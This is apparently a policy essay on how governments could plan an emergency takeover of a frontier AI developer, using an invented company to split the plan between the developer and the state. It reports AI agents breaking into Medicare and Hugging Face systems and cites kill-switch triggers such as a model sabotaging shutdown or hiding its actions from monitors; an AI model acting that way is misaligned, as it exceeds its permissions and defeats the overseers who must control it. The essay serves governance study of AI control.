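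Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar break-ins at Australian government sites and found none. It began the search after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website during testing between May and August. Whether a developer or a government designs a search, it can miss problems that nobody thought to look for.

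The Medicare break-in did little direct harm, and Albanese said so. A developer would probably tell ministers about a more alarming incident sooner. But discovering the break-in took the longest, and a more dangerous agent might be better at hiding what it had done.

### What governments have found out for themselves

Governments learn about models partly by testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate what new models can do, sometimes before release and with access that the developer grants. These tests can help an authority decide when to intervene, as a bank's accounts help its supervisor. They help less with deciding how to intervene, because a tester can measure how well a model hacks without knowing which building it runs in.

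Evaluators inside the company would find out more. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work within their organisations. They would soon learn which teams run the training systems and whom people call when something breaks. But their job is to judge safety, and the company would presumably want a say in what information they could share outside it. If employees suspected evaluators of gathering material for a takeover, they would probably tell them less.

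The White House has relied on AI companies to supervise themselves. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

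In early December, officials and the signatories agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of independent board members should also meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Medicare.

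If the companies do all this, they will know more about their own agents, and a planner could later ask for that information. The published milestones do not include giving any of it to the government. The auditors will work for the companies that hired them. American bank regulators also relied on banks' internal checks in 2026, but the regulators had the power to demand more.

In October, Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is responsible for building a system through which AI companies would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate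 "delayed notification". The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so for now it has little means of enforcing that warning.

The task force's recommendations are due by about February 2027. Clayton has said it is considering compulsory reporting, and its charter includes that question, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report covering "model control and accountability". That phrase could include planning for a government to take control of a model, but it could equally mean keeping developers in control of their own models.

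The task force may do better at finding out who depends on the models. It plans to consult providers of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and its reported scope includes energy, transport, financial services and emergency services. Companies in those industries could tell officials which AI services they cannot do without, and officials would not need a developer's permission to ask.

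Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the task force had no durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Such authorisation matters for takeover planning. The FDIC can prepare to seize a bank because Congress gave it the power to do so. An agency without a comparable power could plan only for what a developer agreed to or an emergency law allowed.

The Justice Department announced its own AI task force in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's work as coordinating investigations and lawsuits, setting enforcement priorities and advising on legislation. This may help punish a company after an incident, but prosecutors are not preparing to run the company.

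Australia has looked more directly at its own readiness. After the Medicare incident, it ordered a review of the government's arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Terms of Reference*). In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could penalise developers for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

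The published recommendations call for officials to consider deadlines for reporting but set neither a rule nor a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Some reports nevertheless described the reporting duty as if it already existed. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, so that part may pass easily. A duty to supply material for a takeover plan would test their cooperation more.

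The full review is secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, so it may contain emergency plans that outsiders cannot judge. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could test models and investigate incidents. The Single Resolution Board had the same trouble finding bank planners.

### What they could not write without the developer

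A government could draft a useful part of a takeover plan now, without a developer's cooperation. It could decide which official would order the takeover, who would run the company immediately afterward and how ministers would hear about an incident within hours. Lawyers could work out which powers exist and which would need new legislation. Officials could also ask hospitals, banks and power companies what they would do if a model became unavailable. Most of this work would also be useful in an emergency that didn't lead to a takeover.

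For the operational part, however, officials would need the developer to tell them where every copy of the weights is, how to halt each kind of system, and which employees have the necessary passwords. They could try to learn some of this from cloud contracts or former employees, but they would have no way of knowing what they had missed.

The answers would also go out of date quickly. A bank's legal structure may stay the same for a year, but a developer can copy its weights to a new data centre or start thousands of agents in an afternoon, so an annual filing would be of little use. The developer would need to be able to produce a current list whenever the authority asked. OpenAI's delay over Medicare suggests that at least one leading company could not have produced a reliable list in the summer of 2026.

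Suppose a government decides it must stop a dangerous training run at a developer whose models also help hospitals schedule operations. The training run and the hospital service may share a data centre. An engineer could stop the run without interrupting the hospital service if the developer helped. Otherwise, officials could order the operator to shut down the whole data centre, or let the run continue while they looked for someone who knew which machines to stop.

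## Three ways to assign the drafting of an AI takeover plan

A government could have the developer draft the takeover plan and then approve or reject it. It could also draft the plan itself from information the developer must supply, or split the drafting with the developer part by part. No published proposal seems to compare these arrangements for an AI developer, so the arguments have to come from the banking record and from proposals for related AI laws.

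### An invented developer

Suppose a developer called Dunmore sells two families of models. One answers questions and drafts documents, and its customers include a tax agency and a group of public hospitals. The other runs agents that write software and do research. Of Dunmore's three data centres, the northern one serves the document models, the eastern one trains new agents, and the western one does both. Dunmore also rents machines from two cloud companies.

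On a Friday evening, ministers receive evidence that an agent in training has been breaking into other organisations' computers. Dunmore disputes the evidence and refuses to stop the training run. A law, also fictional, lets the ministers take control of the company after 72 hours' notice, so officials and Dunmore both have until Monday evening to prepare.

Dunmore could use that time to hide copies of its models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection carrying ten gigabits a second would copy it in about 27 minutes, so Dunmore could make roughly 160 copies before the deadline. The plan would therefore have to start on Friday with an order forbidding Dunmore and the cloud companies to copy, move or delete any weights. Officials could enforce that order only if they already knew where the weights were.

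### If the developer drafts the plan

Dunmore's engineers and lawyers would write the whole plan, and a regulator would accept it or send it back, as American regulators do with Title I plans. If the next version was no better, the regulator could forbid Dunmore to start large training runs until it had fixed the plan. A developer would probably fear this more than a fine. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill now before the House of Representatives, would fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke the general requirements, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. That is at most $730 million a year, less than 4% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion.

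The plan would most likely fail because it was too slow, and Dunmore could make it slow without writing anything false. The plan might allow 12 hours for Dunmore's lawyers to confirm that the order is valid, 24 hours to warn customers, 24 hours to back up its systems, 18 hours to pause the training run in stages, and 12 hours to check the result. Each step sounds prudent, but together they take 90 hours, and the government has only 72. Dunmore could also require approval at each step from an executive the government intends to dismiss.

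This kind of sabotage is inferred from the developer's incentives. A regulator would have trouble spotting it from the text alone, but could limit it by timing the steps in a drill. The Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has a similar weakness. A company that received an emergency order would have to act "as soon as practicable", and the company knows best what is practicable. Officials could inspect its records and premises afterwards. The bill would also have the government publish voluntary standards for shutting models down.

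Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave even more to the developer. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that companies would have to build a kill switch and be responsible for using it. In September Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass the bill without a vote, partly because he feared it would cover ordinary software, such as tools that analyse prescriptions. A switch controlled by Dunmore would not help the ministers, since Dunmore thinks the training run should continue.

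Dunmore's managers would learn from drafting the plan. They might discover, for instance, that the hospitals' service stops whenever the training system in the western data centre does. But a company left to plan for a disaster will concentrate on how the disaster would affect the company. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, says executives at leading developers have been privately planning for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. OpenAI told Axios that it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, but the story says the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

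If the regulator rejects Dunmore's plan, the obvious fallback is to cut the power to all three data centres. *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) points out that this wouldn't be enough, because data centres have backup generators. It would also stop the hospitals' service while leaving any agents on rented machines running. Dunmore would know that ministers didn't want to cut the power, so the threat would give it little reason to write a better plan. To make rejection a serious threat, the state would need a fallback it was willing to use, and would have to do much of the drafting anyway.

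### If the state drafts it

A public planning office would write the plan. Dunmore would have to answer standard questions, admit inspectors and put a named officer in charge of the answers. The sanctions would apply to false, late or missing information.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal AI law, proposes disclosure rules that a planning office could borrow. The government would penalise knowingly false statements but protect a company that corrected its own mistakes in good faith, and would never punish a company just for making a truthful disclosure. This last protection would make Dunmore less reluctant to look for problems. ARI wants developers to have "real input" into safety standards, but wants the government to write them. It makes that argument about standards for frameworks and doesn't discuss takeover plans.

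People often doubt that officials have the skill to write the plan. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, mention the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in this area. ARI is more hopeful and thinks the government can maintain deep expertise, but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously as the number of developers grows.

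There are still only about five frontier laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which suggests that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one by a new private industry. Ten planners for each laboratory would make 50 people, about a sixth of the staff the Single Resolution Board was supposed to have by the end of 2015. It would still be hard to hire 50 people who understand how a frontier developer runs its computers, but the task looks more manageable than planning for 130 banking groups.

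Delay would be harder to fix. The institute was reviewing a proposed framework that would require a federal body to test models before release but would let a developer release its model anyway if the testers missed their deadline. A late takeover plan would cause a similar problem. The ministers would have no plan on Friday evening, and Dunmore would have had no reason to help the office finish one.

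Even a plan finished on time would probably omit anything nobody thought to ask about. Suppose the questionnaire covers data centres and cloud contracts, but Dunmore has also sent an early version of its agent to a testing company abroad. Dunmore could answer every question truthfully without the officials ever learning of that copy.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have officials think about takeovers in advance. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The programme would develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. These would be policy options for Congress, and an official who had to find the right machines at Dunmore would need much more detail.

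A mediocre state plan could still be better than improvising, which is the realistic alternative. The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 reportedly followed a warning from Amazon's cloud company about a way around the safeguards of one model, Fable 5. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that cloud companies, AI laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised the decision. It also says nobody had settled who had the authority to make it. The officials were only limiting access to models, whereas taking over Dunmore would require many more decisions in the same three days.

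### A plan in the wrong hands

Ministers could use a ready-made plan to seize a company for political reasons. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows how a motive could arise. Anthropic accepted lawful national-security work but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who sets such limits. A government that lost such a negotiation could try to remove the limits by taking over the company if it had a takeover plan and a loosely worded law.

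Adam Thierer opposes government control of AI altogether. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. Wasinger and Yang accept that a government could abuse emergency powers, but argue that law and institutional checks constrain those powers in a democracy. For a shutdown, they would require extraordinary evidence, rapid independent authorisation, later review by courts and Congress, and automatic expiry.

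Their answer works only if the checks apply before the damage is done. ARI would have an emergency order take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. That is reasonable for an order to stop an activity such as a training run, which the company can restart later. But a government that had taken over Dunmore could copy the weights to a military network in half an hour, and a judge who ruled against the takeover a week later could not undo the copying. The plan should therefore keep the weights where they are, and leave the models' restrictions in place, until a court has ruled.

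Leaks are a danger under any design, since a thief who got the plan would learn where the weights are and which employees to bribe or threaten. If Dunmore keeps the plan, its own agents might also find it, because they work on the company's computers. Dunmore would have to store it on machines that no agent can reach.

If the state holds the plan, it could encrypt the sensitive pages and split the key into five shares, with any three enough to open them. A court, the regulator, the interior ministry, the legislature's audit office and Dunmore could each hold one. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of having its share stolen in a year. A plan held by a single office would have a 5% chance of leaking that year, while thieves would have only about a 0.1% chance of collecting three shares. If each holder had a 10% chance of being unreachable on the weekend of an emergency, officials would fail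 to assemble three shares less than 1% of the time.

These figures depend on the optimistic assumption that the holders' failures are unrelated, when one attack could fool several agencies. Still, a government that controlled both the ministry and the regulator would need help from a third holder, and Dunmore couldn't block the others by refusing.

### Dividing the plan part by part

The developer is much better suited to writing some parts of the plan than others. Its suitability for each part depends on what it knows that officials don't, how far its interests differ from the public's, and whether officials can check what it writes. Each part also needs testing in a drill, since a plan that looks sound on paper may fail in use.

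**Inventory of weights and access rights.** Dunmore has a very large advantage in compiling this inventory. In normal times it wants to know where its weights are, if only to stop competitors from stealing them, but when a takeover approaches, a copy left off the inventory becomes valuable to it.

Officials could check the list by making their own. Suppose Dunmore lists 40 copies. Working only from cloud bills and network records, the officials find 25, and 20 of these are on Dunmore's list. They have found half of the copies Dunmore listed, so if they also found half of all existing copies, there are about 50. The two lists together contain 45, so about five copies are on neither. A deliberately hidden copy is more likely to escape both searches, so the true number could be higher. Employees might know about such copies, and Wasinger and Yang propose rewards for people who expose dangerous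 AI practices.

The inventory would also need updating far more often than a bank's plan. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says developers update their models almost weekly, which would mean about 100 updates in the two years between the largest American banks' filings. ARI would have developers report quarterly on how far they have automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days of discovering it. The ministers have less than four business days, so the drill would require Dunmore to produce a current list within a few hours, without warning.

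**Order of shutdown or continued service.** Dunmore knows which systems depend on each other, but it would not choose the order the public would prefer. It might protect its most profitable customers first. Suppose the northern data centre can carry 60% of normal demand for the document models, the rented machines can carry another 15%, and public agencies account for 30% of demand. Officials could close the western data centre, serve every public agency, and still meet nearly two thirds of the demand from other customers.

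The state should therefore decide which services come first and how long each step may take, while Dunmore writes the technical instructions. In a drill, engineers would move the hospitals' service out of the western data centre on a quiet night, and officials would time them. Pausing the training run would cost more. If the eastern data centre has 100,000 chips and an hour on each is worth $2, a ten-hour pause would waste $2 million of computing. Officials might practise this pause once a year and use smaller runs in between.

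Wasinger and Yang also suggest building features into the chips to verify their location and disable them when the law requires it. Officials would then depend less on Dunmore's instructions for stopping a run, but they would still need to know which chips were serving the hospitals.

**Essential staff.** An outsider would struggle to name the people who keep Dunmore running. But the company has a moderate conflict of interest, because it might list executives it wants to protect and omit engineers it wants to move to a new company. Officials can test the list by having Dunmore run the document models for a weekend with only the listed people at work. The drill might show that the service also depends on a contractor who manages the cooling, or on someone at one of the cloud companies.

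It would not show whether those people would stay after a takeover. Discussing China, The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised laboratory could fall behind if its best researchers left, even if it had privileged access to state computers. Officials mainly need people who can keep existing services running and stop the agents safely, and these people may be easier to retain than top researchers. The plan should still name at least two people for every essential job and set aside money to keep them.

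**Conditions for takeover.** Dunmore will usually be the first to know what its agents have done, but the government may know things that Dunmore does not. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that the federal government has capabilities no company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence. It also says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. How much danger justifies a takeover is largely a matter of judgement, and a developer has a strong incentive to set the threshold so high that nothing would meet it.

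Wasinger and Yang want the law to define the triggers for an emergency shutdown in advance, because a real threat may develop within hours. The Kill Switch Act lists such triggers. According to Anadolu Agency, the government could act if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or unintentionally caused $100 million in economic damage. But the bill's emergency provisions mostly concern behaviour outside structured testing, so the attack on Hugging Face in July might not have triggered them. They might not cover Dunmore's agent either, because it is still in training.

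A takeover is more drastic than a shutdown, so its conditions should be stricter. The Kill Switch Act lets officials start by limiting access, reducing a model's computing power or disabling one capability. Ministers who had tried none of these measures would have a weak case for seizing Dunmore, unless they could show there was no time to try them.

Officials could test the wording by giving several groups the facts of a past incident, as people knew them on each day, and asking whether the conditions were met. The wording would be too vague if the groups disagreed, and too broad if all of them would have taken over a company because of a minor incident.

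**Conduct after takeover.** This part would cover who runs Dunmore, what they may do with the models, and how the takeover ends. Dunmore knows little about this that officials couldn't learn, and it has a conflict of interest because it wants to be returned to its owners quickly and with generous compensation. But the government has a conflict too, because it would be writing limits on its own use of the models. A legislature should therefore write the main rules, and a court should supervise them. The Cairo Review expects a direct takeover to raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution that would be hard to settle quickly, so as many as possible should be settled beforehand.

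*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a related scenario in which the US government directly controls the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work). It recommends that the project keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and that it remain able to turn away from rapid development. It also recommends that officials plan from the beginning for what comes afterwards. This advice would matter at Dunmore because officials who had seized the company to stop a dangerous training run might be tempted to finish it themselves.

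In a drill, someone playing a minister could order the new managers to use the document models to search citizens' tax records. The managers should refuse, and a record of the order should reach the court without the minister having to send it.

The table gives the results for all five parts. The ratings are reasoning about an invented company, not findings.

| Part of the plan | Developer's advantage in information | Conflict with the public's interest | Can officials check its statements? | Drill | Best author |
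|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of weights and access rights | Very large | Moderate, but large when a takeover is near | Mostly, with their own search | Demand a current list without warning | Developer |
| Order of shutdown or continued service | Large | Large | Yes, by timing the steps | Move public services and pause a training run | State sets priorities and time limits, developer writes instructions |
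| Essential staff | Large | Moderate | Partly | Run the service with only the listed people | Developer |
| Conditions for takeover | Moderate | Very large | Only the facts behind them | Apply the conditions to past incidents | Legislature, advised by officials |
| Conduct after takeover | Small | Large, and the government has its own conflict | Only technical claims | Give the new managers an improper order | Legislature, with a court supervising |

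The sanctions would differ too. Dunmore would pay a penalty for a false inventory, and if it failed a drill, the regulator could restrict new training runs until it passed. For the state's parts of the plan, the law would need to set deadlines and have the legislature's auditors report publicly on whether officials had met them.

A divided plan would probably fail where one section depends on another. For example, the state's section might assume that officials can stop the agents without affecting the document models. If Dunmore later moves both onto the same machines and correctly updates its own instructions, but nobody tells the state officials, the plan will no longer work, even though each section is accurate about what its author controls. To prevent this, one official should be responsible for the whole plan and rehearse it in full at least once a year.

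### An outside author or auditor

A government could also bring in a private organisation. Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from some lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. He doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and he wants different approaches to compete.

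This would be a poor way to produce a takeover plan. A developer that feared a takeover could stay out, and protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse would do little to persuade it to join. If it did join, it could choose the body that asked the fewest questions about where its weights were. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but he designed his system to certify a developer's standard of care, and a developer has more reason to want that certificate than a plan for its own seizure. An outside author would also have to get the facts from Dunmore and the conditions from the state, so another party would hold the secrets without adding much knowledge.

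Outsiders would be more useful as auditors. They could search for unlisted copies, time the drills and check whether the developer's and the state's sections still agreed. The developer would have an obvious interest in choosing a lenient auditor. ARI deals with this problem in its rules for private verifiers of safety frameworks:

- Developers pay the fees into a fund that the regulator runs.
- No verifier may earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.
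- Verifiers rotate, and the rules restrict their staff from moving to the companies they examine.
- In the final phase, the developer chooses one verifier for each area of risk and the government assigns another. A marked difference between their conclusions leads to a review.

Two auditors working separately would also produce the two lists needed to estimate how many copies are missing. ARI would let private verifiers judge whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. The same division would suit a takeover plan. An auditor can report that Dunmore took 31 hours to pause a training run, and the government should decide whether that is acceptable.

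There are only about five developers to examine, so government staff could do most of this work themselves, as the Institute for Security and Technology suggests for model assessments. Independent auditors may be more useful for examining the sections the state writes, because government staff have less reason to criticise those.

### Which developers would have to take part

Compulsory planning could favour large companies. If the staff, records and drills cost $15 million a year, that would be 0.15% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 15% for one that spends $100 million. The smaller company might give up on training advanced models, leaving the market to companies like Dunmore. Fist, Khan and colleagues share a broader version of this concern in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want any preparation for automated AI research to avoid creating a regulatory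 apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies.

A high threshold would protect small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation of frontier AI should apply to large companies, as much of American financial and insurance regulation does, and suggest identifying them by annual spending on research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. This approach suits a takeover plan because officials would take over a company, including its buildings, contracts and staff, rather than a single model. The plan's duties would also continue when the company replaced one model with another.

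ARI's blueprint sets a lower threshold, covering a developer that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. That may suit a safety framework, but the example suggests it would be too low for a full set of takeover drills. ARI also expects more efficient methods to let cheaper models catch up with today's best, so any threshold based on money or computing will eventually exempt a dangerous developer. Officials could ask developers just below the threshold for only an inventory, emergency contacts and a tested way to stop the agents.

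Even a well-placed threshold could give Dunmore another advantage. A hospital might choose Dunmore over a smaller competitor because the government has a plan to keep Dunmore's service running. Similarly, banks could borrow more cheaply when investors expected the government to rescue them. The government could reduce Dunmore's advantage by requiring public agencies to keep a tested backup for any AI service they can't do without, whichever company supplies it.
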